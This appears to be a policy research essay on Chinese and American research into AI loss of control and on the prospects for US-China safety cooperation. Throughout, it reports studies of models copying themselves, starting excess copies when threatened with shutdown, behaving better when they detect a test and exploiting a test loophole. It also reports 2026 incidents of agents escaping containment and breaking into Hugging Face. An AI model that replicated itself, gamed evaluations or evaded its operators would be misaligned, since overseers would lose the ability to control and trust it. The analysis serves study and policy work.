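In the best-known Chinese experiment, in December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether AI systems could make working copies of themselves without human help. They gave two models software tools and told them to replicate. A model from the American company Meta succeeded in 50% of trials, and one from the Chinese company Alibaba in 90%. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

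These results showed that the models could copy themselves when told to, but not that they would do so without being told. The models also started with access to a machine, whereas an escaped system would have to find computers and pay for them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested more of these steps in April 2025 and found that models could complete many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither set of results describes the systems of late 2026.

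Later Chinese research examined what models do when nobody asks them to replicate. In September 2025 Boxuan Zhang and colleagues, including a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory, put 21 models in charge of simulated computer services. Some tasks required extra copies of a program, for example when demand rose, and some included a threat to shut the model down. The researchers gave each model a risk score based on how often it made more copies than the task needed and how many extra it made. More than half of the models scored above the researchers' safety limit of 0.5.

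The researchers chose that threshold themselves, and an overcautious system administrator might also start too many copies. The excess could therefore reflect poor judgement about the workload rather than a tendency towards self-preservation. Either way, an agent that started too many copies on a company's real machines would be a control problem.

In May 2025 Yihe Fan, Pan and other members of the same Fudan group studied whether models behave better when they recognise a safety test. Models trained to reason step by step recognised tests 16% more often than other models. Adding a basic memory made a model 2.3 times as likely to recognise the test, and its safety score rose by 19%. A developer that relied on such a score would think its model safer than it was. TC260 described this behaviour sixteen months later, though the committee may have learned of it elsewhere, since Western researchers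 were reporting it too.

Not all Chinese findings are alarming. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published a survey of leading models that sorted them into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk. No model reached a red zone. For self-replication and strategic deception, most were green and a few reasoning models were yellow. But a year later, Thorbecke (2026) reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in a test environment. Thorbecke also reported that a paper co-written by the founder of DeepSeek, another leading developer, called the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

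### Is it licensed research?

The definition fits reasonably well. The state employs most of the researchers, uses the subject in its diplomacy and could stop the work at any time. Licensed research may still be honest, and these scientists have published some unwelcome results. The Fudan group reported that Alibaba's model copied itself more reliably than Meta's, a result that a propagandist would have reversed or left out. Both companies had released these models openly, so foreign researchers could repeat the test.

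Scientists in China can evidently publish the conclusion that AI systems deceive their testers, copy themselves or might threaten human survival. It is hard to find any who conclude that China should halt its most advanced AI projects even if America continues, that the party's supervision of AI is failing, or that a particular Chinese military system could escape control. Detailed accounts by Chinese companies of their own models' escapes are also scarce, and it was foreign testers who reported the Kimi K3 case.

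Censorship is only one possible reason for these gaps. Scientists may avoid a subject before any censor sees it, or they may disagree with the missing conclusions. Few Americans want their own country to halt alone, either. Chinese models may also have caused fewer incidents. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

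*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared September 2026 blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu wrote freely that AI would soon match his skills and that competition forced him to keep working on it anyway. But he broke off when he began to describe a future in which AI brought about communism, explaining that he was worried about the censors. He was guessing how they would react, and one post cannot establish what can be said across China. Still, it suggests that AI's consequences for the political system may be a more sensitive subject there than the danger from AI itself.

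Outsiders can judge the published experiments by repeating them, but this does not show which studies officials have refused to fund. There is no well-known case of the Chinese government stopping a study of loss of control. That is mildly encouraging, but a study that ended at the proposal stage would be unlikely to become well known.

### Does China have "doomer groups"?

Fear of losing control of AI appears in China's official frameworks, in university research and in the leader's speeches. Sacks's claim that China has no "doomer groups" pressing for a pause is roughly right about organised campaigns, which the party restricts anyway, but wrong if it means that nobody in China seriously fears losing control.

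Individual scientists have gone further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the March 2023 international letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a statement that May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He kept his post and continued to speak publicly about AI risks. His case shows that at least one prominent researcher at a state institution could publicly support a pause.

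The Chinese government could also slow the country's AI development without a campaign, but so far it has shown little sign of wanting to. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The absence of campaigners is therefore weak evidence of Chinese opinion, though Sacks can fairly say that China is not slowing down.

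### Conviction or diplomacy

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes the concern seriously. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), he and Scott Singer read the second framework as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, and found growing concern about loss of control. Sheehan also recognises the suspicion of American motives. In an interview that Siegel quotes, he said that Chinese state media present American safety appeals as an attempt to decide how the rest of the world may use AI while leaving American companies unregulated.

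He added that each country knows its own debate is a mix of conflicting views but tends to see a conspiracy in the other's. This explains rather well both Sacks's argument and that of the Global Times, which took the agreement of three competing American executives as a sign of a plot.

Sceptics think the Chinese statements are mainly diplomacy. Thorbecke notes that TC260 published the third framework in English as well as Chinese, clearly with Western readers in mind. In July, Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xiong's *Riding the wave of innovation* (2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, calls the organization a "public good", but it would also give China a leading role in writing international rules. Calling for human control also makes China look responsible while Trump rejects regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety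 Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that scholars debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policy. It also says that the internet regulator uses the annual frameworks to stay influential without issuing binding rules.

The purely diplomatic reading does not easily explain the timing or audience of these documents. TC260 wrote about AI seeking power in September 2024, two years before Amodei's essay, and the guidelines on agents are addressed to Chinese developers, not foreign governments. The party also has a selfish reason to fear any powerful system that does not obey it. But none of this has yet required China to give up much. It would be stronger evidence of conviction if a leading Chinese company delayed an important model because it had failed a test for loss of control, but there is no well-known example.

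A government that mainly wants to look responsible may protect scientists nearly as much as one that fears losing control of AI, because it needs researchers who can publish and speak to foreigners. Velikhov's group benefited from a similar need in 1983. But the government's motive would matter if a Chinese laboratory found that an important domestic system was already evading its operators. Officials who feared losing control would want to know at once, though they might still keep the finding secret. Officials interested mainly in China's reputation would have even less reason to let the laboratory publish it.

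## Can American and Chinese researchers cooperate without strengthening each other's AI programmes?

If a Chinese laboratory found a way to stop AI models from evading their operators' control, it could make both countries safer by explaining the method to American researchers. But sharing the method might also help American companies sell better models, because customers want models that follow instructions. An American laboratory with a similar discovery would face the same problem. Knowledge that researchers share to prevent accidents may help a rival build more useful or more powerful AI, even if nobody gives away a secret and everyone means well.

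### How a safety method becomes a better product

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite as safety research that also improves performance. People look at two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

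1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

An answer that scores two points higher than another should therefore win about 88% of the time. Developers then train the original model to give high-scoring answers.

The formula does not depend on why people prefer an answer. The training encourages answers people like, whether because they refuse to help a poisoner or because they repair a spreadsheet. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but lacked this training. Later that year the company used the same method to make ChatGPT.

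Reliability has a similar double effect in agents. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task and has a 1% chance of departing from its instructions at each step. It completes the task correctly with a probability of

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If a safety method cut the chance of departing to 0.1%, the figure would rise to about 90%. The agent would be easier to control, and a company could give it much longer jobs.

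Some safety devices can be shared without strengthening a rival. In the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons. Locks on Soviet bombs made Americans safer without making the bombs more powerful.

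### Grading the work by danger

Bucknall and 21 co-authors looked for AI safety work that is more like the lock than like RLHF. They considered four ways cooperation could harm a country. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then graded four areas of work.

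| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

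Protocols are written standards and procedures, mostly based on what both sides already know. Verification could include checking how much computing power a company used to train a model. The two sides can agree in advance what to check, as the Open Skies Treaty countries did when they limited the resolution of cameras on surveillance flights. But an inspector in a data centre might also learn about its chips and security systems. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and infrastructure means shared computers and software.

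The paper concludes that protocols and verification are the most suitable areas for cooperation, though it does not advise rivals to avoid the other two. The grades are based on expert judgement rather than a count of actual leaks. None of the 22 experts worked at a Chinese institution, and two were at the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding cooperation safe. The paper also does not assess how much good each kind of work would do. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that the other side needs.

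The next table grades some narrower subjects that researchers who work on loss of control would want to know about. The first four grades follow the paper closely, although it covers only the standards for reporting incidents, not the reports themselves. The last two grades apply the same criteria to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and to training methods, which the paper does not grade.

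| Kind of work | Danger of leaking capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Minimal | Both sides already have the knowledge |
| Incident reporting | Minimal for a short warning, more for a full technical account | Details of an escape may show how to build a more capable agent |
| Verification methods | Minimal | They confirm claims that a developer has already made |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance also work outside tests |
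| Interpretability | Moderate | A researcher who finds out why a model fails may be able to fix it |
| Training methods | High | They change the model directly, as RLHF does |

Cooperation can only reveal a method that the rival does not already have. Scientists at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of RLHF in 2017, so an American who explained it to a Chinese colleague today would reveal nothing new. Rivals also have quicker ways to learn than attending safety meetings. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company that can train its own model on a better model's answers has little to gain from discussing what counts as an incident.

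### A shared test for self-copying

Researchers at Fudan University have tested whether AI models can copy themselves. Suppose an American company and the Shanghai laboratory wanted to develop a common test for this ability.

The test would probably do little to advance AI anywhere. Developers compete for high scores on public tests, but few would want to advertise that their model is good at escaping.

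The danger of helping the rival catch up is greater. To find out whether a model can copy itself, testers have to get its best performance, so they give it tools and let it recover from mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" was useful in evaluations and also made models better at many ordinary tasks. Software that helps a model recover from a failed attempt to copy itself would also help it manage a company's servers. The side with the better software would lose part of its advantage by sharing it.

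A test that relied on security flaws in real networks would put other secrets at risk, so the researchers could build a simulated network with invented flaws instead. To guard against backdoors, they could publish the test's code and pay outsiders to find problems in it, as the paper suggests for verification software. Giving the rival's scientists access to an unreleased model would create the greatest opportunity for harm.

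The two laboratories could therefore share the simulated network, the scoring rules and a definition of a successful copy, while each tested its own models with its own tools. This would protect both sides' secrets, but a laboratory that put little effort into its tests would get a reassuring result, and the other side would have no way to tell. American scientists can partly solve this problem by downloading China's open models and testing them thoroughly. Chinese scientists cannot do the same with the leading American models, which are closed, so they would have to take more on trust.

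### When sharing is worth the risk

A country that shares a safety method may lose part of its lead, but it also becomes less likely to suffer from an accident in the rival's laboratory. Let q be the reduction in the probability that the rival loses control of its AI, and C the damage this would do to the country that shares. Let s be the number of months of lead that it gives up, and V the value of one month. Sharing is worthwhile if

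q × C > s × V.

If losing control of AI would be 1,000 times as bad as losing a month's lead, a method that shortens the lead by a month is worth sharing as long as it reduces the probability of losing control by more than 0.1 percentage points. If losing control would be only 20 times as bad, the reduction has to exceed five percentage points. Nobody can measure either harm with any confidence. People who disagree about sharing therefore often disagree about how bad loss of control would be or how much a lead is worth, and further study of leaks would not settle either question.

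A harder objection is that the rival may respond to a safety method by taking more risks. A laboratory might be holding back a powerful model because it cannot control the model. If foreign scientists solve part of that problem, the laboratory may release the model sooner, which could make q close to zero or even negative.

Some former American officials defend talks for a different reason. They say that discussing safety gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This is a good answer to Americans who think that only China learns from such meetings, but it also gives Chinese security officials a good reason to stop their scientists from attending.

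The worst bargain would ease controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises about safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should reject any such deal. The chips would increase China's capability immediately, whatever it used them for, while the United States would find it very hard to check whether China had kept its promises.

### The unofficial dialogues

The best-known meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, were among the founders. Like the early Pugwash conferences, the dialogues bring together small groups by invitation. They have published these statements:

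| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers about these abilities |
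| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies and support independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should demonstrate safety before deployment, and governments should agree on limits that others can verify |

None of these proposals explains how to build a better model. It is harder to say whether they changed anything. The Beijing statement named self-copying as a "red line" in March 2024. China's first official framework mentioned the danger that September, and the Fudan group used the phrase "red line" in the title of its paper in December. But researchers had been discussing self-copying for years, so the idea in the two later documents could have come from elsewhere.

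There is better evidence that international contact in general made the subject respectable in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It says that senior Chinese figures helped to legitimise AI safety as a possible policy priority by joining the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and an international statement on extinction risk. If so, foreign contact has helped Chinese scientists to study loss of control at home, although similar contact ruined Parin in 1947.

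Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met privately with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to DailyAI, which cites the Financial Times. The public learned of the meetings only months later. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, were absent, so the developers of China's leading commercial models at the time may have heard about the talks only second-hand, if at all.

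In late April 2026, three Americans from non-profit organisations went to China to discuss loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe making "the American case" on the subject while listening to their Chinese counterparts. They did not represent the US government, but they went two weeks before Trump met Xi in Beijing, with AI on the agenda.

That autumn Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that counts Chinese safety papers, toured the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico report that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and at events around the United Nations General Assembly.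 Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not answer Politico's questions.

Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and a possible coordinated slowdown. Ng recalled that the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Both questions are directly relevant to the charge that only America would restrain itself. Concordia could tell the Americans what Chinese researchers think, but it could not make promises for the Chinese government or a company such as DeepSeek.

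In these briefings, Chinese visitors explained Chinese work to Americans, so any leak was at least as likely to benefit the United States. Neither side is known to have announced an agreement or a joint experiment afterwards. The main result of the visit was probably that some OpenAI employees better understood what their Chinese counterparts believe.

### The official dialogue and the incident line

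The first official American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. In November 2024 the two presidents did agree that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

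The governments tried again after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced the plan in general terms. According to Semafor, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would be about keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", which means criminals and terrorists rather than AI systems that escape control.

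The first meeting took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This gave the dialogue a regular place in a process that both presidents cared about. It also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, which made it easier for either side to ask for a commercial concession in return for cooperation on safety.

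Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September the two governments published similar but not identical accounts of what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
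| Subject | Risks and benefits of advanced AI | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident line | A bilateral channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so a Chinese official who took the American term literally could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was outside the dialogue's scope, even if the difference in wording is only a matter of taste.

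*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. The incident line was still only a plan. On 10 November Bessent described a broader agenda than he had in May. It would include how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Both subjects are closely related to the risk of losing control of AI.

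A week later, the November round was still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the round took place before the end of the month, and neither government is known to have published a result.

The rules for alerts will largely determine whether the line is useful. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved only American companies, so officials in Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing. But OpenAI's agent could as easily have entered a Chinese network, and an early warning could then have helped Chinese officials recognise the intrusion as an accident rather than an attack. A government that had launched an attack could also call it an accident, so a warning would be more convincing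 if it included something the other side could check, such as the addresses from which the agent was operating.

A short warning of this kind would reveal little about how to build AI. The bigger difficulty is that a government may not want to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a model, or may lack people who can judge an incident quickly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has yet brought together the necessary skills in model testing, national security, industrial policy and diplomacy. According to a commentary from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, China has also not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of it.

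### What keeps researchers apart

Both governments have also made ordinary contact between scientists harder. The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases were against academics accused of hiding links with China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

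Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities as the programme was ending. They reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. But the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reported in 2024 that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably explain part of the increase. If the programme caused much of the rest, it drove to China some of the expertise it was supposed to protect.

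These figures cover all the sciences. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers became Americans' most common foreign co-authors in 2017 and remained so, though most American papers had no foreign co-author. The data stop before 2023, so they cannot show the effect of more recent tensions, but they suggest that the China Initiative did not stop American and Chinese scientists from writing papers together.

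American trade restrictions have had less predictable effects. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days after the department clarified the rules. In March 2025 the department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to host the 2024 dialogue on red lines, on the same export blacklist. The listing does not forbid anyone to talk to the academy's scientists or read their papers, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise an American researcher against meeting them.

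China restricts contact more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. According to other reports that spring, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

Chinese companies have also become harder to visit. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the commission's first trip of this kind to China in seven years. Razdan reports that they met officials, think-tank experts and business representatives, but not the leading technology companies they had asked to see. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called this "itself a data point".

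The refusal is weak evidence about the companies' attitude to safety, since the commission was collecting material for a report on China's military, economic and technological development. An executive had little to gain from meeting it and might have seen his answers quoted to justify new sanctions. But the refusal fits what happened in Geneva in 2023, when the largest Chinese companies also stayed away. Concordia's staff could travel to San Francisco and explain what Chinese researchers think about loss of control, but Americans have much less chance of meeting the engineers who train China's most powerful models.

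## Which of the Cold War conditions hold for AI research today?

During the Cold War, governments held most of the evidence that outsiders wanted, such as war plans, weapons data and the addresses of anthrax victims. Today, private companies own the strongest AI models and hold most of the evidence about how those models behave. Several of the seven conditions drawn from the Cold War cases therefore work differently for research on loss of control. The table gives a judgement on whether each condition holds in each country. The confidence in brackets reflects how easily new information, for instance about funding or unpublished work, could change that judgement.

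| Condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Patron: someone with standing in the state protects the work or pays for it | Partly holds (high) | Holds (medium) |
| Publicity: the state gains when people hear of the findings | Partly holds (medium) | Partly holds (medium) |
| Shared danger: the findings count against both sides | Holds (medium) | Holds (medium) |
| Repeatability: others can repeat the work without secret data | Partly holds (high) | Partly holds (high) |
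| Independence: the rival supplies neither the money nor the agenda | Holds (medium) | Partly holds (low) |
| Counterpart: scientists in the rival state study the same question | Holds (high) | Holds (high) |
| Separation: the subject touches no secret programme or protected doctrine | Fails (medium) | Partly holds (medium) |

### Patrons, publicity and shared danger

American research on loss of control has no reliable protector in government, but companies, universities and charities all pay for it, so no official could end it by cutting one budget. The federal testing centre is more vulnerable to officials' decisions. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That reporting line might protect the centre's budget,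 but it could also make it harder for the centre to publish results the White House dislikes.

The Chinese state, which employs most of the country's researchers, also lets them work with foreigners on this subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University and a research academy under China's industry ministry. They all took part as individuals, but a ministry's institute would be unlikely to send staff to such a meeting against the ministry's wishes. Confidence is only medium because nobody knows whether the state's permission would still protect researchers after a very damaging finding about a Chinese system.

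Both governments gain from some findings and lose from others. Washington can use evidence that Chinese models are unsafe, but has less use for evidence about American ones. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Beijing gains from general warnings, which support its call for international rules. In July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at length on deceptive AI and the possibility of catastrophic harm. The state press would be less receptive to a Chinese company's account of how its own model escaped.

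The danger is shared because an agent that escaped in one country could reach networks in the other within seconds, and researchers have found worrying behaviour in both countries' models. But this judgement depends partly on the research itself. If loss of control turned out to be unlikely, or easy to contain within one company, the two countries would have much less to fear from each other's accidents.

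Researchers on each side almost certainly have counterparts on the other. Xudong Pan, who led the Fudan experiments on self-copying, contributed to the Singapore document alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Who can repeat the work

Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones, depending on the ability. If a new kind of deception first appears in a closed model in December 2026, outsiders might be able to study it in an open one between March and December 2027. This assumes that open models keep pace and develop the same behaviour, which they may not.

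Open models help American scientists more than Chinese ones, since the leading American models are closed. A Shanghai laboratory that doubts a result from Anthropic usually has to wait for a comparable open model or rely on whatever access the company allows.

Limited access matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to evade its controls once in every 1,000 trials. The probability that an outsider sees nothing in 1,000 trials is

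0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

After 3,000 trials it is about 5%. Someone who has downloaded the model can run as many trials as they can afford, but a company can cap the number on a closed model. The outsider also needs to know the conditions of the original test. Casper and Mindermann point out that results can depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software around a model, and they want evaluation reports to describe these.

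A computer scientist who distrusts a company's account of its newest model needs the company's help to check it, whereas a chemist who distrusted the government's carbon-14 figures in 1958 could measure the air. This dependence is the biggest weakness in the position of AI researchers, because repeatability had the best support of the seven Cold War conditions.

### Companies that warn, and products that improve

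Nobody has produced evidence that China funds American research on loss of control or sets its agenda. Confidence that it does neither is only medium, because outsiders cannot inspect every grant. Confidence about foreign influence on Chinese research is lower still, because Chinese scientists draw on American companies' reports and little is publicly known about how much foreign money, if any, supports independent groups in China.

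American researchers depend more on AI companies than on China. The companies employ many of them, supply models to others and publish many of the best-known results. Companies that warn of danger may also profit from regulation, because the cost of complying is often similar for large and small developers. If new rules cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million. Warnings can also be good advertising, because buyers may assume that a system dangerous enough to need rules is also very capable.

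But self-interest does not explain everything these companies publish. A company that admits its own agent broke into another company invites lawsuits and investigations, so the admission is more credible than a general warning. Many people who take the danger seriously are also hostile to the companies. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement about the company's risk-taking. The statement drew more than 1,000 signatories, according to the centre's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). These people would be unlikely to take part if the warnings were only a sales campaign for Anthropic.

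The separation condition does not hold in the United States, because the government treats AI leadership as a national goal. When the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American delegate described AI as one of the technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). American research on fallout and nuclear winter also survived without separation, so its absence is a stronger reason to expect accusations than suppression.

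In China, the official frameworks allow scientists to study loss of control, provided they avoid military systems and the party's supervision of AI. Confidence is medium because those boundaries are mostly unwritten, and few researchers seem to have tested them.

The commercial value of safety research affects separation in both countries. According to Casper and Mindermann, doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents. Companies therefore have a reason to fund safety research even when politicians attack it, but also a reason to keep the most useful methods secret. The commercial value also lets an official describe publishing a safety method as a gift to the rival's industry. Nobody could have described a study of nuclear winter that way, because it did not help anyone build a better bomb.

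### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Siegel finds some reason for optimism in the 1987 missile treaty, which the superpowers signed despite deep distrust. But she warns that AI is a poor analogy for nuclear weapons, largely because private companies own it.

Private ownership of AI models changes who has to agree before a rival's scientists get access. Gorbachev could overrule the head of a weapons laboratory and let Americans put a detector next to a warhead. An American president has less power to open a company's unreleased model to Chinese scientists, and the company's shareholders might object. Companies also have customers in many countries and competitors who would like to see their secrets. But a company can disclose a failure without the military's approval, and its employees can resign and publish their reasons.

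Nuclear weapons are much easier to count than AI models, and harder to copy. Distant seismometers can detect a bomb test, but a dangerous training run may look from the outside like any other use of a data centre. A copied AI model works as well as the original.

Some researchers therefore prefer other comparisons. Casper and Mindermann mention Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. Aviation is a good model for rivals who want to share accident reports, because passengers who fear one company's aircraft may avoid the other's as well. It is less useful for predicting how officials will treat the researchers, because people seldom accuse crash investigators of treason and airliners do not determine which country is the leading power.

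The nuclear cases are more useful for understanding the accusation than for predicting what outsiders can check. The accusation does not depend on whether AI resembles a bomb, but predictions about checking depend on it heavily, and the comparison is weak in that respect.

### Reactions to the test escapes

Incidents disclosed between July and September 2026 provided evidence missing from laboratory studies, because they affected companies outside the tests. OpenAI reported in late July that an agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

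The UN panel, whose 40 members include experts from both countries, published an assessment of the OpenAI incident on 21 September. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a goal that nobody intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The difference matters politically because, if carelessness is the whole explanation, companies need only better security and a government can ignore the rest of the research. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control,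 but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

Some of the government action that followed the escapes had begun before them. In June, the administration said it would ask companies to submit models with advanced hacking skills for voluntary tests, according to *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, so the escapes cannot explain that decision. The White House first responded to the escapes by monitoring the situation, Revell (2026) reported on 23 July in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. Trump also said he was looking at controls on AI.

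Congress took more new steps. Six House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities force companies to shut down a model, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 代理失控釀網攻，白宮提「AI 強制關閉」法案* (2026). The proposal became public within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors may have been working on it already. In November, 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety. In a press release quoted in Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), they said that the escapes "underscored the need" for Congress to understand the risks. This is the clearest link between the escapes and a political act, because the politicians stated it themselves. But the founders are only about 6% of the House, and 19 of them are Democrats.

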